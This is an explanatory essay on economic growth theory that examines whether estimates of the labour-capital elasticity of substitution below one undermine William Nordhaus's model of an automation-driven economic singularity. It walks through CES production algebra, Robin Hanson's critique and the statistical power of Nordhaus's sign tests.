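# Does a low elasticity of substitution between labour and capital refute models of accelerating growth?

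## What is the elasticity of substitution, and what is an economic singularity?

Some models of economic growth predict that automation will make growth speed up without limit. Whether they do depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become cheaper. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015; published in a journal under the same title in 2021) built such a model, tested its predictions against American data and concluded that the singularity "is not near". The economist Robin Hanson summarised the 2015 version in a blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, and added an objection that Nordhaus had not counted among his tests: the best estimates of the elasticity are below one, while the model requires a value above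 one.

### Output, income and productivity

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest useful version has two inputs, labour (L) and capital (K), such as machines, buildings and software. Output is then Y = F(K, L). In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models with advanced automation, Trammell and Korinek (2020) make the usual assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone less than doubles output, because the number of workers stays the same.

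An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, since a firm that paid less would lose its workers, or its rented machines, to a rival. Under constant returns these payments add up to total output, so all income goes either to the owners of capital (the capital share) or to workers (the labour share). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labour share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counts all other income as capital's, which would make the capital share 47%. That count is generous because it includes depreciation, mineral royalties and proprietors' income.

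Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences in output. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles its output in 35 years, while one that grows 20% a year doubles it in less than four.

Part of growth comes simply from using more labour and more capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is what remains after subtracting that part. The method, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets out, weights each input by its share of income:

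TFP growth = growth of Y − (capital share × growth of K) − (labour share × growth of L)

The bureau's figures for 2025, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), illustrate the calculation. In American private nonfarm business, capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%. With weights of roughly 0.4 and 0.6, combined input grew 1.7%. Output grew 2.6%, and the difference is TFP growth, which the bureau reports as 0.8% because of rounding. TFP is an indirect measure of technical progress because it also reflects better management, larger scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses.

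The bureau's equation also puts technology outside the production function, where it favours neither input. Nordhaus puts it inside the function and applies it only to capital. Economists call this kind of progress capital-augmenting, because it has the same effect as adding more machines. If A is the productivity of capital and K is the capital stock, effective capital is AK. A rise in A increases TFP in proportion to capital's share of income, so with a capital share of 40%, a 10% rise in A adds about 4% to TFP.

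### What σ means for a firm

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one percent, with technology held fixed. Joan Robinson gave this definition in 1933, a year after John Hicks gave his own (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019, *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*). The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two inputs, constant returns to scale and perfect competition, but Robinson's is easier to interpret.

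When machines become 1% cheaper to rent relative to wages, a firm's response depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, the firm uses 0.5% more machines per worker, but each costs 1% less, so its spending on machines falls by about 0.5% relative to its wage bill. If σ is 1, the increase in quantity offsets the fall in price, and the ratio of machine spending to wages stays the same. If σ is 1.25, the firm uses 1.25% more machines per worker, and its spending on machines rises by about 0.25% relative to its wage bill.

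Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when σ is above one. The word "complements" can mislead, because a firm with a σ of 0.5 still replaces workers with machines when machines get cheaper, though not by enough to offset the lower price. Replacement stops altogether only at σ = 0. Trammell and Korinek give the example of bicycle frames and wheels, where each frame needs two wheels however cheap wheels become. As σ tends to infinity, the firm buys only whichever input is cheaper.

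### The CES production function

Until 1961 most work on production used the Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes σ at one and therefore keeps the capital share constant. That matched the national figures for many rich countries tolerably well, but not those for single industries. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow then introduced a function in which σ can take any value from zero up, so long as it stays the same whatever the quantities of the inputs. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) tells the history of their collaboration. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", and with capital-augmenting progress the function is:

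Y = [a(AK)^ρ + bL^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a and b are positive and, with a suitable choice of units, sum to one. The exponent ρ re-expresses σ in a form that simplifies the algebra. It is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one and positive when σ is above one. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but it approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = (AK)^a L^b, as ρ approaches zero.

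The CES function is a kind of average of effective capital and labour. The average is closer to the scarcer input when ρ is negative, so that input limits output, and closer to the more plentiful one when ρ is positive. Knoblach and Stöckl note that, as a result, gross complements are both essential, so without workers there is no output however many machines there are, while gross substitutes can each produce something alone.

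If each input earns its marginal product, the function also fixes how income divides:

capital's income / labour's income = (a/b) × (AK/L)^ρ

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, and capital per worker then doubles while A stays the same. The ratio of capital's income to labour's starts at 40 to 60, or two-thirds, and the doubling multiplies it by 2^ρ. If σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio halves to one-third and the capital share falls to 25%. If σ = 1, the shares don't change. If σ = 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's numerical example, ρ is 0.2, so the ratio rises by about 15% and the capital share rises to about 43%. The same formula gives output and wages.

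| σ | ρ | 2^ρ | New capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Rent per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 25% | +25% | +56% | −61% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% | +32% | +32% | −34% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 43% | +33% | +26% | −28% |

Wages rise in every row, and they rise most where machines are the poorest replacement for workers, because the extra machines make labour scarce. Output hardly differs between the last two rows, but a single doubling of machines is too small to show how much σ matters. With σ = 0.5, even an unlimited supply of machines would raise output per worker by only two-thirds above its starting level, because labour would limit production. With σ = 1.25, adding machines could raise output per worker without limit.

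Doubling A, the productivity of each machine, would have the same effect on output, wages and income shares as doubling the number of machines, because only the product AK enters the formula. In general, the input that grows faster gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one. De La Grandville and Solow (2016) call this the standard proposition about σ in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*.

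For a whole economy, σ depends on what customers buy as well as on how firms choose to produce. When machines get cheaper, goods made mostly by machines also get cheaper, and customers buy more of them. That raises the economy's ratio of capital to labour even if no firm changes its methods. Knoblach and Stöckl distinguish this aggregate elasticity from the purely technical one within a firm, and add that institutions influence both. Empirical studies usually measure the combined result, which Knoblach and Stöckl do not regard as a fixed constant.

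The words "with technology held fixed" also matter because new technology could change σ. The central question in the later version of Trammell and Korinek's survey (2023) is whether, and when, AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. A measurement of σ under older technology could not rule out such a change in σ.

### Three things called a singularity

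The word "singularity" is older than its use in economics. Nordhaus finds it in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, which recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Writers on computing later used it for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Economists who write about growth use it in at least three ways, all of them about output rather than intelligence.

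Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. The exact number is a convention, but anyone could use the national accounts to check whether growth had passed it. The definition leaves open what happens afterwards. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, describes an economy in which human input no longer limits production and growth climbs towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30% a year. If growth settled at 25%, that economy would have passed Nordhaus's threshold without accelerating for ever.

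The other two senses come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In what they call a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. For example, a growth rate that starts at 2% a year and doubles every 20 years passes 20% after about 66 years and keeps rising, but output is still finite at every date.

A Type II explosion, or finite-time explosion, is stronger because output becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose output first doubles in 35 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Any finite number of doublings then takes less than 70 years in total, so output passes every finite level before year 70.

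No real economy can do that, as Trammell and Korinek acknowledge. They add that eternal growth at a constant percentage is also physically impossible, though economists routinely assume it in their models. They treat both as descriptions that might fit for a while, until land, energy or something else limits growth. This seems sensible. An economy that followed a Type II path even part of the way would be transformed long before the mathematics broke down.

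Writers often leave it unclear which sense of "singularity" they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II event and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave a date of about 2045, as predicting the start of a Type I path. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) correctly notes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish the two types, though they hardly need to, since both paths cross his 20% threshold. Proof that growth has an upper limit would rule out both types, but it would rule out Nordhaus's singularity only if the limit were no higher than 20% a year.

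Nordhaus looked for early evidence of a singularity using what are effectively sign tests, which check whether a measured trend goes up or down as a model predicts, regardless of its size. For example, his model predicts a rising capital share, so it passes if the share rises and fails if it falls.

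## How can steady technical progress make growth accelerate?

In the model behind these predictions, growth accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes", as Hanson put it on Overcoming Bias. Information capital, meaning computers, software and related equipment, improves by the same percentage every year, and people save the same fraction of their income. Nordhaus contrasts this with an older family of models in which output funds research, and growth explodes if research has increasing returns. He writes that empirical economists have not taken that prospect seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated and partly because research probably has diminishing returns. His own model makes no assumption about research, and its growth accelerates because σ is above one.

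### The growth equation and its three cases

The economy produces one good, which people can consume or install as new capital. Output is Y = F(AK, L), with constant returns to scale, and K is information capital alone. Nordhaus includes all other capital, such as factories and houses, with labour in L, which grows at a slow constant rate n. σ therefore measures how readily information capital replaces labour and other capital together, not how readily all capital replaces labour.

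All technical progress goes into K, whose productivity A grows at a constant rate h. People save a constant fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate sY/K − d. The growth of output is the average of the growth of the two inputs, weighted by their income shares. If α is capital's share, then:

growth of Y = α × (h + sY/K − d) + (1 − α) × n

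If information capital earns 2% of income, a 10% improvement in its productivity adds only 0.2% to output. Long-run growth therefore depends on how that income share, α, changes, which in turn depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

When σ equals one, α is constant. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, and solving the equation for that rate gives n + αh/(1 − α). With α at 20% and h at 10%, output per worker grows 2.5% a year indefinitely.

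When σ is below one, α falls towards zero as effective capital outgrows labour, and output growth falls towards n. Output per worker stops rising even though computers keep improving at 10% a year. This result also depends on the assumption that progress never makes labour more productive. *The Elasticity of Substitution and Endogenous Growth* (Leung, 2003) studies progress that benefits both inputs equally, and finds that output per worker then keeps growing at the rate of progress when σ is below one. A low σ therefore means only that better machines cannot sustain growth by themselves. Trammell and Korinek note that developed countries have in fact raised the productivity of labour by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

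When σ is above one, α rises towards one. Capital then produces nearly everything, and output is close to cAK, where c is a constant. Output per machine, Y/K, therefore rises at the rate h. Since a fixed fraction of that output becomes new machines, the growth rate of the capital stock rises too:

growth of Y ≈ h + scA − d

The middle term grows at the rate h, so if h is 10% a year, the term doubles about every seven years. The growth rate therefore rises without limit, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion.

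The rise in α would speed up growth even if nobody could build more information capital, but only to 10%, the rate at which capital improves. Growth passes 10% because the economy makes its own machines, and better machines make more machines.

### How the capital share moves

Because the CES function makes the ratio of capital's income to labour's proportional to (AK/L)^ρ, the logarithm of that ratio changes each year by:

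ρ × (growth of AK − growth of L)

At Nordhaus's elasticity of substitution, σ = 1.25, the exponent ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is 0.2. Suppose effective capital per worker grows 13% a year, 10% from better machines and 3% from more of them. The log of the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share then rises by 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.026 a year. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, this ratio has to rise sixfold, from two-thirds to four. That takes a 7,776-fold (6^5) increase in effective capital per worker, or about 70 years at this pace.

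Capital's share of income, α, follows an S-shaped path. It changes by roughly 0.026 × α × (1 − α) a year, or 0.05 percentage points when the share is 2% and 0.65 points when it is 50%. An economy could be decades into this process with very little change in its income statistics.

With σ below one, the same law implies that the capital share falls as effective capital per worker grows, and it can fall quickly. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same 13% growth would cut a 40% capital share to 20% in under eight years. But if labour also becomes more productive, L in the law becomes effective labour, and the share stays constant whenever the two effective inputs grow at the same rate. A stable capital share is therefore compatible with any value of σ. It could be stable because σ is close to one, or because progress has raised labour productivity about as fast as effective capital per worker has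 grown.

Trammell and Korinek describe an exception to the link between acceleration and a rising capital share. In their example, machines can build machines with no human help, while consumer goods come from a Cobb-Douglas function of machines and labour. Consumption accelerates as the machines improve, yet labour keeps a constant share of the income from consumer goods. If labour and capital were gross complements in making consumer goods, labour would still hold consumption back. The exception requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one in the production of consumer goods, and they set it aside as an edge case.

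### The ceiling when σ is below one

How tightly does labour limit output? Hold labour fixed and let effective capital rise to x times its starting level. The CES function then gives:

output / starting output = [capital share × x^ρ + labour share]^(1/ρ)

The shares are those at the start. With σ below one, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows. Only the labour term remains, and output can never rise by more than the factor:

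(1 / labour share)^(σ/(1 − σ))

*Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004) reprints an early article by the economist John Pitchford that contains an equivalent limit on output per worker. With a labour share of 60% and σ = 0.5, the limit is a factor of 1.67, the two-thirds rise mentioned earlier. The table shows how much the limit changes with σ.

| σ | Output after a tenfold rise in effective capital | After a hundredfold rise | Ceiling |
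|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 2.68 | 3.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.34 | 4.81 | 99 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 6.31 | none |

If σ is 0.5 or below, a tenfold rise in effective capital already takes output most of the way to its ceiling. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is so distant that it hardly matters: a hundredfold rise, which 10% annual improvement would deliver in just under 50 years, multiplies output almost fivefold. Whether σ is above or below one determines what happens in the infinite long run, but over a century an economy with a σ of 0.9 behaves much more like one with a σ of 1 than like one with a σ of 0.5.

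The ceiling also depends on the improving input's initial share of income. If information capital initially earned 5% of income and σ were 0.5, unlimited free computing would raise output by only about 5%, because the other 95% of income goes to inputs that computing cannot easily replace.

### The simulation, and why wages rise

Nordhaus found the result for σ above one so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labour constant, let the productivity of capital rise 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years", passing the 200% a year at the top of his chart. He adds that the exact timing depends on the parameters, but the pattern holds as long as substitution is elastic and the productivity of capital rises quickly.

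In the simulation, growth crosses his 20% threshold at about the time capital's share passes 80%. With labour constant and capital's share at 80%, the growth equation implies that 25% growth in effective capital produces 20% growth in output. Of those 25 percentage points, 10 come from better machines and 15 from building more of them.

Wages also rise rapidly, and by year 80 they are growing 200% a year, even though labour's share of income is falling towards zero. In a CES economy with constant labour, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output. At σ = 1.25 they therefore grow four-fifths as fast as output, and labour's share shrinks at one-fifth of output's growth rate. At σ = 0.5 wages grow twice as fast as output, but only until output reaches its ceiling. Wages stagnate only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, because extra machines then don't make workers scarcer.

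The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon considered the same question in *The Shape of Automation* (1965). He believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but expected them to keep productivity rising without accelerating it much. Under competition, an innovation that lowers costs at existing wages and interest rates must eventually raise one or the other. Simon reasoned that savers would supply enough capital to keep interest rates nearly constant, and he assumed that capital's share of income would be nearly constant too, so almost all of the gain would go to labour. Nordhaus thinks the constant share was Simon's mistake, because if machines could duplicate people, capital's share would rise and productivity would accelerate.

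In the 2015 version of his paper, Nordhaus mistakenly says that the rate of return on capital falls to zero as growth accelerates. In his equations the gross return is αY/K, and when σ is above one, both α and Y/K rise, so the return rises too. The return falls when σ is below one.

An average wage can also hide large differences between workers. Nordhaus considers an economy in which unskilled workers are perfect substitutes for information capital while skilled workers are not. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of machines, while skilled wages rise rapidly. His historical example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add long columns of figures in their heads and were paid extra for it until mechanical calculators arrived.

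Even the average wage could fall in a model with a different structure. Trammell and Korinek imagine one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots become more efficient, investors move capital from people's equipment into robots, which makes each worker less productive. Wages then rise only if the human sector improves fast enough to make up for the lost equipment. This can't happen in Nordhaus's model because all of its labour works with all of its information capital.

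### The same mechanism in consumer demand

Spending patterns can change growth in a similar way. In Nordhaus's demand-side model, a single input produces two consumer goods, information and handicrafts. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly, or not at all, in handicrafts, so competition lowers the relative price of information. The relevant elasticity measures how readily consumers substitute one good for the other, and is separate from σ.

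As with a firm's spending on machines, relative spending on information falls as it gets cheaper if the elasticity is below one, and rises if it is above one. The log of the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year by:

(demand elasticity − 1) × (productivity growth in information − productivity growth in handicrafts)

This law has the same form as the one for the capital share, but uses prices instead of quantities. Nordhaus assumes that getting richer does not by itself change the share of spending that consumers devote to each good.

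The case with an elasticity below one is Baumol's cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s for the performing arts. A play needs as many actors as it ever did, but theatres must pay wages that keep up with the rest of the economy, so tickets become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying tickets, spending shifts towards sectors where productivity isn't growing. The economy's growth rate is an average of its sectors' growth rates weighted by spending, so it falls towards the rate of the slowest-growing sectors.

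Nordhaus calls the opposite case "Baumol's cost euphoria". If the elasticity is above one, spending moves towards the fast-improving sector and average growth rises, but slowly. With his figures of 10% productivity growth in information, none in handicrafts and an elasticity of 1.25, an information sector that starts with 2% of spending would have about 2.6% after a decade. Its contribution to annual consumption growth would rise from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points. At that pace, information would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending.

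Cost euphoria also has a limit that the supply-side model lacks. Consumer goods are not used to produce more goods, so growth can approach the faster sector's 10% but never exceed it. Nordhaus calls this outcome a demand-side singularity, yet an economy with these numbers would never reach the 20% growth he uses to define a singularity. To reach it, the economy would need a consumer sector whose productivity rose by more than 20% a year and which eventually took most of people's spending.

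### Growth from saving alone

Economists knew long before Nordhaus that a σ above one can sustain growth with no technical progress at all. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked through an example in 1956 with a σ of 2. Output per machine falls as machines pile up, because each has fewer workers to go with it. When σ is above one, however, machines can produce something alone, so output per machine never falls below a floor. With A set to one, the floor is a^(σ/(σ − 1)). Capital always grows at least as fast as the saving rate times this floor, so capital and output per worker rise for ever if:

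s × a^(σ/(σ − 1)) > n

Here s and output are net of depreciation. If people save too little to meet the condition, or the workforce grows too fast, output per worker settles at a constant level, as it does with Cobb-Douglas. With Solow's σ of 2, the condition is sa² > n.

Pitchford, in the article that Dowrick and colleagues reprinted, extended the analysis to every value of σ. He showed that when the condition holds, output growth slows towards the rate on the left-hand side and never falls below it. Saving alone can therefore sustain growth for ever, but it cannot make growth accelerate.

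de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, restated the condition as a threshold for σ:

threshold = 1 / [1 + log a / log(s/n)]

A higher saving rate lowers the threshold, and faster workforce growth raises it. If labour productivity also grows at a rate g, n + g replaces n. Above the threshold, income per person then grows permanently faster than g.

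The threshold for σ is quite high with realistic numbers. The formula uses units in which initial capital equals one year's output, so for a real economy s must be multiplied by the actual ratio of output to capital. The threshold is about 1.9 if capital is worth three years of net output and earns 40% of income, people save 10% of net income, and the workforce grows 0.5% a year. At Nordhaus's value of 1.25, output per machine could fall to 1% of its starting level, so saving alone would sustain growth of only about 0.03% a year.

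His simulation therefore hardly depends on the older result. It accelerates because A rises, which raises the floor under output per machine. As long as people save a constant positive fraction, however small, a steadily rising floor must eventually make capital grow faster than labour.

### Saving decisions and scarce land

People might not keep saving a constant fraction of income. Pitchford doubted that firms would stay keen to invest as the return on capital fell. This is a fair worry about growth from saving alone, but when capital keeps improving, its return rises. Leung let households choose how much to save and found that, with steady technical progress, an economy can settle into balanced growth only if σ is no higher than one. If σ is above one, capital per worker grows ever faster, whatever the growth rate of the workforce.

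Households might respond to high returns by saving less, since they could become rich without much effort. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences, this response is too weak to stop the acceleration. It could stop it only if people's willingness to postpone consumption in return for interest fell fast enough as they grew richer.

Land and other natural resources are a more serious limit, because nobody can build more of them. If such a resource is a gross complement to everything else, it eventually halts growth, and its owners end up with nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. They focus on a milder case in which land keeps a fixed share of income, as in a Cobb-Douglas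 function, and technical progress raises the productivity of all inputs together.

If land is the fixed input, growth settles at the rate of technical progress divided by land's share of income once capital can substitute well enough for labour. With progress of 1% a year and a land share of 5%, that rate is 20% a year. If labour were the fixed input instead and earned two-thirds of income, the same progress would give growth of 1.5% a year.

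## How are such models tested by signs, and what can a wrong sign show?

An economy could follow Nordhaus's model for decades before its growth rate looked unusual. Nordhaus therefore worked out which other measures should change in the meantime, and in 2015 he checked seven predictions against American data up to about 2013. One is about what consumers buy, and the other six are about production.

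### The seven tests of 2015

The consumer test checks for Baumol's cost euphoria: the goods whose prices fall fastest should take a growing share of spending.

The six production tests assume that σ is above one and that effective capital, AK, grows faster than labour. The growth equation then implies three trends, each of which is a test: capital's share of income, α, should rise, and productivity and wages should both grow faster and faster.

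Capital goods should get cheaper at an accelerating rate. In the model, one unit of output always buys one new machine, and machines improve by h a year, so the price of a machine of constant quality falls by a steady h a year relative to output. The overall decline accelerates because wages rise ever faster, which makes the price fall ever faster relative to wages, and because information capital becomes a larger part of all capital goods.

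The real capital-output ratio, meaning the quality-adjusted capital stock divided by output, should rise as well. Its growth rate is:

(1 − α) × (growth of AK − growth of L)

This is positive whenever effective capital outgrows labour.

Finally, information capital should become a larger part of the total capital stock. The model does not predict this directly, because it lumps factories and houses together with labour. But with σ above one, information capital earns a growing share of income, and the value of a capital good should roughly follow what it earns.

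The table gives the results, along with those of the revised list that Nordhaus published in 2021.

| Measure | Prediction | 2015 result | 2021 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods with fast-falling prices | Rising share | Negative | Not on the scorecard |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative | Negative |
| Capital share | Rising | Positive | Weakly positive |
| Price of capital goods | Falling ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
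| Real capital-output ratio | Rising rapidly | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | Positive | Weakly positive |
| Wage growth | Rising | Negative | Dropped |
| σ | Above one | Not on the scorecard | Ambiguous |
| TFP growth outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss the gains | Not on the scorecard | Negative |

In 2015, two of the seven tests were positive, but those trends were so slow that Nordhaus put the singularity at least a century away.

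### What changed in 2021

In the journal article, Nordhaus removed the consumer test from the scorecard because cost euphoria cannot make growth accelerate without limit. He also dropped the tests of wages and the price of capital goods, and added two new tests.

One of the tests concerns σ itself. Nordhaus judged that the estimates could not be reliably distinguished from one, and called the result ambiguous. Another test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the gains from digital technology. If firms were getting much more out of their computers than the statistics recorded, industries that use computers should show fast TFP growth, but Nordhaus found no broad sign of it. This test checks whether mismeasurement could explain the failure of the productivity test, whereas the others check predictions of the model.

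The evidence is older than the publication date suggests. The spreadsheets on the capital stock and consumer spending in Nordhaus's *Data and Code* archive (2021) were last modified in June 2014, so this evidence could not reflect any effect of generative AI.

### Hanson's count

Hanson counted only the six production tests of 2015. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that four of the six "are rejected by our best estimates having the opposite ...". He also treated the low estimates of σ as evidence against the model. He called the paper a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fits the data better, but he didn't conclude that a singularity is impossible.

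Of the four failures, only the capital-output ratio moved in the wrong direction, so "opposite sign" is a little strong as a description of them all. Wages were still rising and capital goods were still getting cheaper relative to wages, as the model requires, but both trends had slowed, whereas they speed up in the model.

The elasticity also differs from the other signs because most of them follow from the assumption that σ is above one. If economists knew that σ was below one and would stay there, the model would fail whatever the other tests showed. Since they don't know this, the other tests are partly indirect evidence about σ, and economists estimate σ from some of the same data, especially on income shares. Adding a low σ to the four failures therefore counts some evidence twice. Most estimates also measure substitution between all capital and labour, whereas Nordhaus's elasticity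 is between information capital and everything else.

### Signs with other causes

A correct sign supports the model only if the sign would have been different had the model been wrong. By this standard, some of the tests are much more informative than others.

Nordhaus himself considered accelerating productivity a weak diagnostic because many things can cause it. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that American productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the likely causes predate generative AI. A test that checks only the sign would still count that pickup as a pass.

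Another problem with TFP is that statisticians adjust capital for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as more capital. The improvement then adds to TFP in the industry that makes the computer, while the industries that use it record more capital input. In an economy that followed Nordhaus's model exactly, TFP growth measured this way would stay at s × h, the saving rate times the rate of improvement, even as output per worker accelerated, so output per hour is the safer measure.

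The capital share is more specific, and Nordhaus called it the cleaner diagnostic. Yet it can rise for reasons outside the model, such as higher housing rents. It can also rise when σ is below one, if labour's productivity grows faster than effective capital per worker. A rising capital share therefore supports σ above one only when combined with evidence about which input has improved faster.

The capital-output ratio can't show whether σ is high or low. Its growth rate, (1 − α) × (growth of AK − growth of L), is positive for any σ as long as effective capital grows faster than labour. When σ is below one, α falls, and the ratio rises faster for a given growth of effective capital. Failing this test is therefore evidence against a different assumption, that capital as a whole is improving rapidly. Nordhaus found that the ratio was rising for information capital but slowly falling for total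 private capital, so the assumption held for computers and software but not for buildings and most other equipment.

The most specific sign is probably the share of information capital in all capital. Computers have improved much faster than other inputs, so if they were poor substitutes for those inputs, their share of capital should have shrunk as they got cheaper.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the capital share and the information-capital share use current dollar values, so errors in measuring quality hardly affect them. He thought these two might be the most useful tests, and they are the two that the model passed. The score of two passes in seven tests therefore makes the model look worse than it should. The main remaining evidence against the model is that the two trends are slow.

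### Tests that share the same numbers

Several of the tests are also linked by accounting identities, which hold in any economy. If wages are deflated by the price of output, as Nordhaus deflated them, then:

growth of wages = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour share

When the labour share starts to fall, the capital share starts to rise, so the model passes the capital-share test. But for any given productivity growth, the same fall reduces wage growth, which makes the model more likely to fail the wage test.

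The price test repeats the wage test in another form, because Nordhaus measured the price of capital goods relative to wages. When wages grow more slowly, that relative price falls more slowly. The price of all private fixed assets relative to wages fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012, a slowdown of 1.0 percentage point. Over almost the same period, real wage growth in the whole economy dropped from 2.0% to 1.1%. This 0.9-point drop accounts for nearly all of the failure of the price test.

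Nordhaus gives another identity in a footnote:

real capital-output ratio = (value of capital / value of output) ÷ (price of capital / price of output)

If the value of capital stays at, say, three years' output, the real capital-output ratio rises exactly as fast as the price of capital falls relative to the price of output. The two tests would then be the same, except that Nordhaus measures the price of capital relative to wages.

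The four failures on the production side amount to about two separate facts. The first is that productivity growth had slowed, which slowed wage growth, and slower wage growth made the relative price of capital goods fall more slowly. The second is that quality-adjusted capital had not grown faster than output.

### How often would a correct model fail?

A wrong sign is strong evidence against a model only if the model would rarely produce one if it were true. Nordhaus didn't calculate how often his model would produce one, but the calculation is short.

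Take the settings of his simulation: h is 10% a year, σ is 1.25 (so ρ is 0.2) and labour is constant. Assume also that the stock of information capital grows as fast as output, which a constant saving rate roughly ensures when machines wear out quickly. Growth in output per worker is then αh/(1 − α), the same formula as in the Cobb-Douglas case except that α now rises. Effective capital grows at h/(1 − α). Putting that into the law for income shares gives a simple result:

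growth rate of α = (1 − α) × ρ × h/(1 − α) = ρh = 2% a year

Over 30 years information capital's share of income therefore rises by a factor of 1.82, wherever it starts.

Suppose that annual productivity growth scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, independently from year to year, and that all other sources of growth stay constant. If an economist fits a straight line to 30 years of growth rates, the standard error of the estimated change over the whole period is about 0.95 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how often the line would slope downwards even though true growth was accelerating.

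| Starting share of information capital | Share after 30 years | Growth it contributes at the start | Growth after 30 years | Chance of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6% | 0.20% | 0.38% | 43% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 0.53% | 1.00% | 31% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 1.11% | 2.23% | 12% |

With a starting share of 2%, the test is little better than chance. With a 5% starting share, a true model would fail almost a third of the time, and the chance of finding a statistically significant acceleration (at the 5% level, one-sided) would be only about 13%. Reducing the scatter to 1 point would still leave a 23% chance of a wrong sign.

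These figures probably make the test look more reliable than it is, because actual productivity growth moves in long swings as well as from year to year. The drop in wage growth after 2000 was almost twice the half-point acceleration in the middle row. A swing of that size for unrelated reasons would hide the acceleration the model predicts over 30 years.

A failed productivity test is therefore weak evidence that an economy is not in the early stages of Nordhaus's process. It is much stronger evidence against the later stages, because once information capital earns 30% of income, the same formula gives growth above 4% a year, which would be easy to detect.

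Early on, income shares are more informative than growth, since a near doubling of information capital's share would be noticeable even if growth barely changed. The share of all capital would move less. If other capital and labour continued to split the remaining income 40 to 60, the total capital share would rise by 1.0, 2.5 and 4.9 points over the 30 years in the three cases, or at most about 0.16 points a year. Nordhaus measured a rise of nearly half a point a year after 2000, which is too fast for the early stages of his model. Most of that rise must have had some other cause, though it counts as a pass in the sign test.

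### The precedent from 1995

Economists had used trends to reject a growth model before. Nordhaus cites two 1995 papers by Charles Jones. One of them, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested models in which a permanent rise in investment or research effort permanently raises the growth rate. In one common version, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

Jones compared growth with its supposed causes in these models. Investment rates had risen in many rich countries after the Second World War, and the number of American scientists and engineers in research had increased about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth showed no lasting increase. The models could be right only if some other force had happened to lower growth by just enough to offset these changes.

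This was a much more powerful test than Nordhaus's. A fivefold rise in researchers should have raised growth by several percentage points, far more than its normal variation. The cost of computing also fell by about half each year from 1940 to 2012, but in Nordhaus's model the effect on growth is proportional to information capital's small share of income, so flat growth would be unsurprising even if the model were right.

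Jones kept the idea that research drives growth but changed the equation. In his revised model, new ideas become harder to find, so a constant growth rate requires ever more researchers. The wrong sign ruled out a particular assumption about returns to research, and the repaired model is still widely used. Hanson asks for a similar repair when he calls for a singularity model that fits the data better.

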